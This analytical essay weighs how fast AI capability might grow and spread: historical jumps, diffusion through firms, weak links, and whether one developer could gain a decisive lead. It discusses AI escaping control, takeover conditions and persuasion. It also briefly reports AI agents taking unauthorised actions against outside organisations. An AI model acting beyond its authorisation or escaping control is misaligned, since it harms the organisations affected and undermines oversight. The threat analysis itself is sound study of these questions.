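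Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then sixteen years of steady improvement had made them about four times as fast as the record liners, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped all at once. Grace makes a similar point about missiles, arguing that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump before any rocket had the range.

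Whether something counts as a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in size. But naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. People who fit different curves to the same AI data can likewise disagree about whether a new model has broken the trend.

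Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large robust jump. The true rate for technology in general is probably much lower, because AI Impacts looked mainly where it expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, surveys 50 technologies and finds 12 with big discontinuities. Its author guesses that about four, or 8 per cent of the 50, would prove large and robust on closer study, and suspects that even this is too high. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare. Grace came to think they were more common than she had previously believed.

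She also noticed that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. She says this quick observation needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Whether AI is a special case

Trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while all the other trends had an average of 0.7. A ship can be five times heavier than any before it if someone is willing to pay for more ship than anyone needs, as happened with the *Great Eastern*, which never filled its holds. General usefulness is harder to raise this way, and AI companies already spend enormous sums on it, which leaves fewer easy gains for one project to make at once. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image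 recognition errors, had no jump of ten years or more, though Grace warns that two trends are a small sample.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers several reasons why AI might be more likely than other technologies to progress in jumps. One is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm that somebody will discover all at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps. Another reason is that developers can copy a finished AI system onto a huge number of computers. But the same is true of a new audio player, which replaces a slightly worse one on each machine. Copying would cause a jump only if the system were already far better than its predecessor.

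Another argument for jumps is that a machine's skills are uneven. To replace a person, it must be good enough at every part of the job, and by the time it manages the hardest part it may be far better than people at the rest. A self-driving car that is safe enough for all roads, for example, might be superhuman at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them, which spreads the gain over time. The group finds none of the arguments convincing but treats the question as open.

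That conclusion about jumps seems fair, but an intelligence explosion could happen without them. It would depend on the returns to research, and the history of bridges and telegraphs provides no evidence about those returns.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes the threshold very high when a technology is already improving fast. The ECI frontier, the best score so far, has been rising by about 14 points a year. A jump equal to ten years of progress would therefore be 140 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A two-year jump would be 28 points, which by the ECI's formula could take a model from 5 to 78 per cent on a benchmark of typical steepness. AI Impacts would not count a jump of that size, even though it could catch everyone unprepared.

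### Steady ability and sudden scores

A test score can jump even when the underlying ability has risen steadily. One simple measure of ability on a test is the logit, the natural logarithm of a model's odds of passing (its passes divided by its failures). If the logit rises by two with each new model, from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the pass rate, which is e^logit/(1 + e^logit), rises from 2 per cent to 12, 50 and 88. The third model gains 38 percentage points and the second only 10, although their logits rose by the same amount.

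Long tasks can have a similar effect. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent a step, it finishes about 60 per cent of the time, which would look like a breakthrough to a customer who had found the first model useless.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 made what looks like a jump in 2026. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

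The ECI shows no comparable break. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. The last clear changes came in 2024, and they were changes of slope rather than jumps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the ECI to April and a smaller one in METR's time horizons to October.

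The S-shaped curve explains only part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, however. If one treats the scores as pass rates, the odds of success rose more than 300-fold between March and September. The ECI frontier gains 7 or 8 points in six months at its recent pace. On the original ARC-AGI test, which already had a steep slope, a gain of that size would multiply the odds by about five and lift a score of 0.5 per cent to only about 2.4 per cent. Either the new test has an unusually steep slope, or models improved much faster at the skills it tests than they did overall. Developers may well have worked on those skills once the test was public.

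The software around the model mattered just as much. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which had features that OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory. The Foundation treats 62.7 as the like-for-like figure. Anyone who compared 0.5 with 99.9 would mistake a change of software for a jump in the model's ability. Still, users with better software get better results, so an easy change to a harness could suddenly make an existing model much more useful.

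### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best candidate among recent models for a jump in general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, puts its score at about 161 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, based on the company's graph. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored about 153. At the old rate of 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

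The estimated acceleration depends on when the faster trend is assumed to start. Anthropic calculated that growth became 1.86 times as fast if the faster trend starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts with Opus 4.6. The post's eight-month figure comes from the second estimate, which rests almost entirely on the gap between two models. Six months of progress in two months puts Mythos about four months ahead of schedule, which is far short of a discontinuity. The ECI frontier made a similar step in late 2024, when it rose six points in about three months between o1-mini and o1.

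Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks the most likely explanations for the apparent acceleration are chance, catching up and an unusually large training run. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the ECI, so it could improve a lot without advancing the field's frontier much. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, and a company cannot keep increasing size at that rate. Anthropic credited human research and said that AI had not helped significantly, but it kept the details secret.

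Todd also cites outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't come from separate tests. A commenter under his post points out that they convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale. Time horizons could not settle the question either, because both estimates for Mythos are longer than the longest task in METR's test, which took 30 hours. Todd's conversion gives a horizon of about 40 hours, and the other post's gives 87.

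Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and returned to the old trend. But it belonged to a smaller class of model, so it is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's best models were improving and only weak evidence that the jump with Mythos was a one-off.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is more informative because it also covers later models. If Mythos had put the company four months ahead in April and progress had then returned to its old pace, Anthropic would have made 16 months of progress in the year to October. That is 1.3 times the old rate, or about 1.5 times using a straight line fitted through the whole year, so some of the speed-up probably came from other models. However, if Mythos was more than six months ahead, as the larger estimate implies, it could explain most of METR's figure alone. On balance, Mythos looks more like an early sign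 of sustained faster progress at one company than an isolated jump.

### What averages and release dates conceal

A smooth index is weaker evidence against jumps than it appears, because averaging can hide them. If a model went from 5 to 95 per cent on one test out of 40 and stayed the same on the rest, its average would rise by just over two points. That would be a fair summary for most purposes, but not if the test measured the ability to choose which experiments to run, which might be the last thing a self-improvement loop lacked. The benchmarks barely cover that skill, so it could improve abruptly without moving the index. The missile example suggests tracking such skills individually while they are still too weak to matter.

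Release dates can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24. Secrecy can also hide steady progress and then make it look like a jump. If a developer improves its models by 30 points a year but publishes nothing for twelve months, the public sees no progress for a year and then a 30-point leap in one day, equal to two years of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Regularly published scores for unreleased models, with the dates on which training ended, would let outsiders tell such a leap from a real one.

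## How ability becomes influence in the economy

Even a large jump in AI ability would not change much in a hospital immediately. Somebody would first have to build a product on the new model, and the hospital would have to buy it, learn when to trust it and reorganize its work around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their version of the gradual view on such delays. They compare AI to electricity and expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

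### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt. In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage: a language model, a code editor built on it, people making simple apps for themselves, and extreme personalisation.

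The stages take different amounts of time. A company can put a new model into its chatbot in a day. Users need longer to learn what it is good for, and the last stage often requires many people to agree on a change, which may take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

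Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can do far more today than they could 10,000 years ago, but not because their brains have improved. According to the guide, many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI lawyer that became twice as intelligent overnight would still have to wait for a court date. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

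That conclusion depends on what superintelligence means. Outside limits such as court dates and purchasing rules are a strong reason to doubt it if it means power over the world, but they hardly matter if it means outthinking people at research.

The two authors have since narrowed their claim. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In the case for gradual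 change, slow adoption was a reason not to worry much about self-improvement, but the forecast of slow change now assumes that self-improvement will bring no sudden break.

### Weak links

The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so it can never go more than five times as fast.

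In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share goes 10 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 10 times | None |

In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides the work in many office jobs into deciding, executing and delivering, each roughly a third of the total. For a programmer, deciding means working out which problem to solve and how. Executing means writing and fixing the code. Delivering means checking it, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it and being accountable for it. AI has reduced the time spent on executing. If that part took no time at all, a programmer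 would be only 1.5 times as productive, and Narayanan says the other two parts have, if anything, grown to fill the time saved. He adds that the number of employed software engineers is still rising.

Mounk objects that this may describe a passing stage of the technology. AI could learn to judge which problems are worth solving and to test code against a company's needs, and new companies could organise themselves around it from the start. Much depends on whether he is right, because raising the share of the work that AI can do from 80 to 95 per cent raises the limit in the table from 5 to 20. Accountability may last longer than the other obstacles, because customers cannot sue a machine, however well it scores on tests. But laws and contracts decide who is accountable, and a company might accept the risk for a large enough saving. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own work,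 includes a June 2026 essay titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". The employment figures are much better evidence that AI hasn't replaced software engineers than that it won't.

Competition can also cancel out a gain. The guide gives legal services as an example. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft ten times as many documents, neither is better off, and the judge has more to read.

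The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth. As machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and work that improves slowly makes up a growing share of the economy. Farming, for example, became much more productive and shrank to a small part of the economy.

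Suppose machines took over the work of a fifth of all workers at no cost, and those workers moved to the remaining jobs. If the economy needed every kind of output in fixed proportions, total output would rise by 25 per cent and then stop. If people could partly replace expensive things with cheap ones, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output would rise by 56 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, output could rise without limit.

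Cunningham and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with using the same model to derive the conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Weak links hold an economy back only while some remain. The weak-link argument is therefore strong for as long as people are necessary for something important, but it gives no way to estimate how long that will be.

### How factories adopted electricity

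Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is electricity. The carbon-filament lamp dates from 1879, and the first central power stations opened in New York and London soon afterwards. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David, reports that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Motors did not provide half of that power until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. David linked their spread to a five-percentage-point rise in productivity growth in the decade after 1919.

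David's main explanation for the delay, quoted in *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, is that replacing factories built for water and steam was unprofitable while they still worked. A steam-powered factory was stacked on several floors around a central engine, whose belts drove every machine at the same speed. Owners who only replaced the engine with a dynamo saw productivity barely improve, according to the History News Network. The large gains came when they moved to a single floor, gave each worker a separate motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Workers then made more of their own decisions, so they needed more training.

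*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that many manufacturers did not electrify even though doing so brought large gains. It points to finance and infrastructure as reasons. The historian Nathan Rosenberg suggested another in 1976: people who expect a technology to keep improving may wait for a better version. This applies especially to AI, because a firm that spends a year adapting its work to one model may find that the next model does not need those changes.

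Other causes of delay hardly apply to AI, since a firm needs no new building or power line to try a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery has removed an obstacle, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster because people still have to change how they work. A sufficiently capable system might avoid much of that change too. If it could do a whole job as a new employee would, reading the same emails and using the same software, a firm could adopt it without redesigning anything. An electric motor could never adapt to a factory in this way, which is the best reason to doubt that AI will take forty years to spread.

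New firms can also spread a technology without waiting for old ones to change. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of cotton spinning which found that in 1806, firms less than three years old were 58 per cent more productive than established competitors. The newcomers had learned the best techniques from efficient early adopters. By 1840 the gap had largely disappeared, after less efficient firms dropped out. This supports Mounk's expectation that companies built around AI will do what older ones can't, but it suggests that replacing the old ones can take a generation.

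### Adoption figures from 2025 and 2026

By the broadest measure, the share of firms that use it at all, AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. The US Census Bureau's survey of firms found that about 18 per cent used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, a gain of six percentage points a year. At that rate, half of all firms would use it by early 2031. Motors gained about two points a year between 1899 and the 1920s. But this comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm can count as a user after adopting a single tool, whereas the figures for motors measure the share of factory power they supplied.

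Observers disagree about whether AI adoption is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor completely reject the claim that it is unprecedented. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians in November, describes the adoption of generative AI as normal and even boring.

Much of the disagreement is about how deeply people use AI. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day.

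The later adoption of reasoning models complicates the argument. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made ChatGPT choose the type of model automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically, according to the guide. Millions of people no longer needed to change a habit that they had failed to change in a year. Some barriers to diffusion are faults in products, which a developer can fix quickly.

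Software development, where AI adoption has gone furthest, shows how a gain can shrink before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Bottlenecks in other steps do not fully explain this gap, because if each release took as much coding as before, activity and releases would rise together, however slow those steps were. At the top of the range, activity per release more than doubled. Programmers may have written longer programs, split the same work into smaller changes or started projects they had not yet released. The download figures suggest that users have so far gained much less than the rise in coding activity would imply.

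Revenue is harder to reconcile with a long delay. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that curious people will try any app that everyone is talking about, and that a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million, though doubling in a year is still quick for a product of that size. Their reply is less convincing for revenue, because firms seldom keep paying for something they don't use.

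A firm can pay for AI for years before it reorganises around it, as factory owners did with their first dynamos. AI revenue can therefore rise for a while with only small gains in output. The figures show that customers are not ignoring AI, but they do not show that reorganisation, the hard part of diffusion, has gone quickly.

### The developer as its own first customer

An AI company can use its best model in its own research before hospitals or law firms adopt it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported, partly from the company's own data, that AI was already speeding up the development of AI systems. At about the same time, fewer than a quarter of American firms were using AI.

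Slow diffusion therefore does not by itself slow self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues model the two separately, with one set of equations for the research loop and another for economic output. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might quickly get better at finding more efficient algorithms without getting much better at the work that most firms pay for. Their model thus allows research to accelerate while the economy changes little.

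In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, Dean Ball describes what he calls the bearish scenario. Automated research could speed up AI dramatically while most of the public and most policymakers hardly noticed, and commentators would then declare that the promises had been empty. If he is right, weak productivity figures are poor evidence that self-improvement is failing.

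*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that models will improve faster as AI helps to build them, but warns against the reverse mistake of assuming that the economy will keep pace. Its author suspects that many barriers to economic change are harder for better AI to remove than people often think. Cunningham and colleagues add that even research could keep its human staff after AI was able to replace them, because of regulation or slow adoption inside the companies. That seems a weaker barrier than the others, since the companies have both the expertise and a strong commercial reason to remove it.

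Slow adoption can still slow the self-improvement loop by limiting the money available for it. A developer that triples its spending on computing power every year spends 27 times as much after three years, and customers or investors have to provide the money. If firms stopped buying AI because it did not fit their work, the developer's research would eventually slow. Revenue figures show little sign of this so far, and investors who expect an intelligence explosion have a reason to fund it in advance.

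A long period of slow adoption could also end abruptly. If models keep improving while firms hesitate, the system a firm finally adopts will be much better than the one it first considered. Firms often adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and many might reach that point with AI within a few years of one another. Firms would still need time to reorganise, but much of the economy could be reorganising at once.

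### Influence without adoption

The guide says that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This is nearly true by definition for productivity, but much less obvious for a system that could persuade people or break into computers, because neither requires an organisation to have chosen AI for the purpose.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, not their biology. They think a trained team with fairly simple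 software can already get almost everything out of the available data.

A year later, *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that both predictions might already have failed. There is now direct evidence on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction about persuasion still holds on a strict reading, because donating money is not clearly against the donor's interests, but AI did outperform trained people.

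Persuasion depends on adoption because it needs an audience, but very shallow adoption is enough. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and their employers didn't have to reorganise first. How much power persuasion could bring is uncertain. Someone can agree to a donation within minutes, but running a ministry requires many people to cooperate for years while others try to change their minds. For some purposes, though, persuading a few people in the right positions might be enough.

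Computer intrusion requires even less consent. Most organisations adopted computers long ago, and an intruder can exploit whatever those computers control. In 2026, AI agents from more than one leading developer took unauthorised actions against outside organisations. To gain lasting influence from a break-in, an intruder has to keep its access while the owners try to shut it out, and turn that access into money, computing power or control over something people need. More capable AI would help attackers with all of this, but it would help defenders too.

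Narayanan and Kapoor answer this worry with a safety argument rather than with slow diffusion. They argue that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right values, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. They say in the guide that this argument overlaps very little with their economic one, and that someone can consistently accept one and reject the other. The history of electric motors has no bearing on the safety argument, because no motor could act outside its factory. People who expect decades of gradual economic change therefore still need separate evidence that AI systems will stay under control during that time.

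## Whether gains spread or stay with one developer

An AI system that escapes control, or a company that misuses one, can do more damage if nobody else has anything comparable. The last step of the gradual case is that such a lead is unlikely, because gains spread to rivals too quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008 and debated it in person in 2011. The question then was whether those who started an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided.

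### Many small pieces or a few insights

Hanson compares a mind to a city. New York works because many details fit together, and nobody understands all of them. He doubts that anyone will discover a deep theory of cities and use it to build one that is suddenly far better than the rest. If minds are similar, better AI will come from many small pieces of knowledge, and a project that trades and copies them will beat one that tries to find them all itself.

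Hanson also appeals to history. By his count, the world's growth rate has jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the rise of humans, but latecomers to farming and industry still did well. He thinks gains spread more evenly in the later cases because information had become easier to copy, partly thanks to shared standards. There are only three cases, and he calls the evidence useful but weak.

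Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead will be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It will be smaller if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list, so the two disagreed mainly about which of these conditions would hold for AI.

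Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on the ability to learn, and that this ability comes from a few deep insights into how to design a mind. A project with one such insight could build an AI that finds the next. Hanson accepted that this could lead to a takeover, but only if the AI found new insights faster than all the other research teams combined, even while those teams shared their results. He thought insights that powerful were rare.

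Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to have trouble trading knowledge. In 2008, nobody bought ready-made knowledge for a new AI program, and each program learned for itself. Two AIs that saw the same apple would encode what they learned differently and would need a special language to share it. Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to share, so they would stay where they were made. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then settle on common standards.

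Hanson was right that AI projects would be able to trade what their systems learn. The leading developers all use variations on the transformer and train them on much the same text, and their models can share what they know in ordinary human language. Some developers also publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can download these open-weight models and build on them.

The record on insights is more mixed. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, commented that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work. But Hanson also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know, as language models do. Patel and Han found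 that better data improved pretraining more than better designs did, which is also closer to his view. Yudkowsky did no better at predicting the method, since in 2008 he dismissed neural networks as a way to build AI without understanding it.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a more distributed kind of self-improvement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or testing a chip design, with limited time and resources. Automating AI research would mean adding more services. One might propose new model designs, another prepare training data and a third run the tests, and their results would improve the tools that all of them use. AI technology would therefore improve itself without any single system doing so. If one of the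 services could develop new services, the collection could eventually learn to do any task without a general agent that has its own goals.

Yudkowsky had already objected to a similar picture in 2008. He argued that human-level work in a field like biology draws on a whole mind, so an AI that could do only biology would be as strange as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Language models mostly support his view, since the same model can write code, translate and review papers. But companies often use these models as Drexler described, giving many copies separate, limited jobs.

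Drexler describes how the work is divided, not who owns the results. If a company sells its research services, its rivals can use them too. But it could instead run them all privately, as it could a society of agents.

### How close the rivals are

By one count, the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Some of these leads were small, according to scores published by Epoch AI. On 19 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by 156.6 to 155.9. Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead with 157.7. Epoch's margin of error for each of these models spans about ten points, so some changes of leader may be due to chance. The changes are better evidence that the leading companies are nearly tied than that they repeatedly overtake one another.

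Open-weight models are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

Four months is a generous estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier, because a model counts as caught up even if it comes out ahead in only 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the scoring. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure fits the scores better, since the average gap was 8 points and the frontier has recently gained 14 to 16 points a year, or 8 points in six to seven months.

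Newer results cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that open models lagged by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and by about 7 months in a September test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models may always have been weaker at these skills, so the results don't show that the general lag has grown.

The true lag may be longer than any of these. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figures, the general lag would be 8 to 12 months. The post warns that the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance.

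The measured lag also depends on whether it is taken on the day an open model comes out or averaged over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. If no better open model appeared for another three months, the lag measured against GPT-5.4 would grow to 6.4 months. Epoch's daily average accounts for this growth between releases.

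### From a delay to a large lead

A constant delay can hide a growing difference in capability. Let capability mean the amount of research a company's AI can do in a month, and suppose it doubles every T months. A leader four months ahead then has

2^(4/T)

times the capability of its rival. This is about 1.3 times if capability doubles every year, but four times if it doubles every two months. The last column of the table gives the leader's share of all research if it has four equal rivals, each four months behind.

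| Capability doubles every | Advantage over a rival 4 months behind | Advantage over a rival 7 months behind | Leader's share among five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 24% |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 28% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 33% |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times | 50% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | 80% |

The leader's share of research matters because Hanson argues that a takeover requires one project to find new insights faster than all the others together. With a doubling time of two months, a company four months ahead would match its four rivals combined. The table assumes that research output is proportional to AI labour. If a shortage of experiments meant that output grew only as the square root of labour, a company with four times the labour of each rival would do twice as much research as each of them, or a third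 of the total.

If the doubling time fell from twelve months to two, rivals would have to cut their delay from four months to about 20 days to keep the leader's advantage at 1.3 times. AI could help them copy faster, but they would still have to wait for chips and for the leader to release something worth copying. A large training run alone can take longer than 20 days.

Rivals stay a constant time behind the leader only if they speed up as much as it does. If one company's pace doubled and the others' stayed the same, its lead would grow by a year of ordinary progress after one year. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but nobody has made a comparable outside assessment of its rivals.

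A company with more capable technology does not necessarily take over its market. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned researcher Carl Shulman's argument that if one company's software copies of human brains ran 10 per cent faster than its competitors' copies, it would soon take every customer. Hanson replied that being 10 per cent better at one thing, or even twice as good, rarely matters much, because it is hard to be better at many things at once. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, which are inefficient. He cited a study showing that some factories are five times as productive as others, yet the worst take ten years to go out of business.

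This is good evidence that a lead of 1.3 times is harmless, but much weaker evidence about a lead of 16 times, especially since AI models that are ahead on one test tend to be ahead on most of them.

### What keeps gains in and what lets them out

Computing power is expensive, which should favour the largest companies, but catching up takes much less of it than leading does. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 1.8 points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes the experiments before the final training run. Still, this suggests that training costs do little to stop others from reaching last year's level.

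Computing power gives a more lasting advantage in running AI researchers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. The estimate is loose, and extra agents bring diminishing returns. But a rival that copied a leader's model exactly would still run fewer copies of it and fewer experiments.

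Companies can also keep their best models to themselves. Much copying works through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, and this requires access to that model. Suppose a leader uses a model privately for six months before selling it, and rivals then need four months to copy it. The rivals will be ten months behind, although a comparison of released models would show a lag of only four. A company that holds a model back loses revenue and may lose customers to competitors, so it has good reason to release early, though less so if the model is worth more for research than as a product.

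Secrecy about methods often fails. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its first reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own method. Knowing that something works tells competitors where to look. Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

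Anthropic evidently believes that its current methods are worth copying. When McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report, originally about 100 pages, he warned of handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to The Indian Express. Even METR did not see everything, since the interviews with staff excluded particularly sensitive topics, according to thezvi.

The redactions support both sides. If rivals could not use Anthropic's methods, as Yudkowsky expected of AI systems with different designs, Anthropic would have little reason to worry about revealing them. But if its advantage consisted of thousands of small details, as Hanson's view suggests, a 100-page report could not reveal much of it. For the report to give rivals a useful roadmap, at least a few facts must matter a great deal and not have leaked yet. This evidence is indirect, since a company preparing to sell shares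 may hide anything commercially sensitive to be safe.

Several of the ways gains spread could weaken as AI does more of the research. As Trammell noted, copies of an AI presumably won't leave for a competitor. Competitors learn less from distillation if the strongest models stay private, and companies publish less when each discovery speeds up the next. The lags measured so far are short, but they come from a period when people did most of the research and companies sold most of their best models, so they may not stay short if progress speeds up.

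Theft is an exception, because a more valuable model attracts more thieves. Someone who stole a model's parameters would get all its abilities at once, though not the computers to run it at scale or the research for its successor. Hanson suggested that the world would have time to respond to an intelligence explosion that took two years. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before.

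### Several companies or everyone

Suppose five companies stay within a month of one another in AI capability. No single company could easily overpower the rest, and if one lost control of its system, the others might have systems good enough to help contain it, though those systems might share the same fault if they had been trained in similar ways. Competition would keep prices down, which would benefit customers. But the managers of five companies would still decide what the world's most capable systems did, and everyone else would have little say unless governments intervened.

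Those five companies might also all be in one country. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The lead can therefore change between companies every few weeks while staying in one country.

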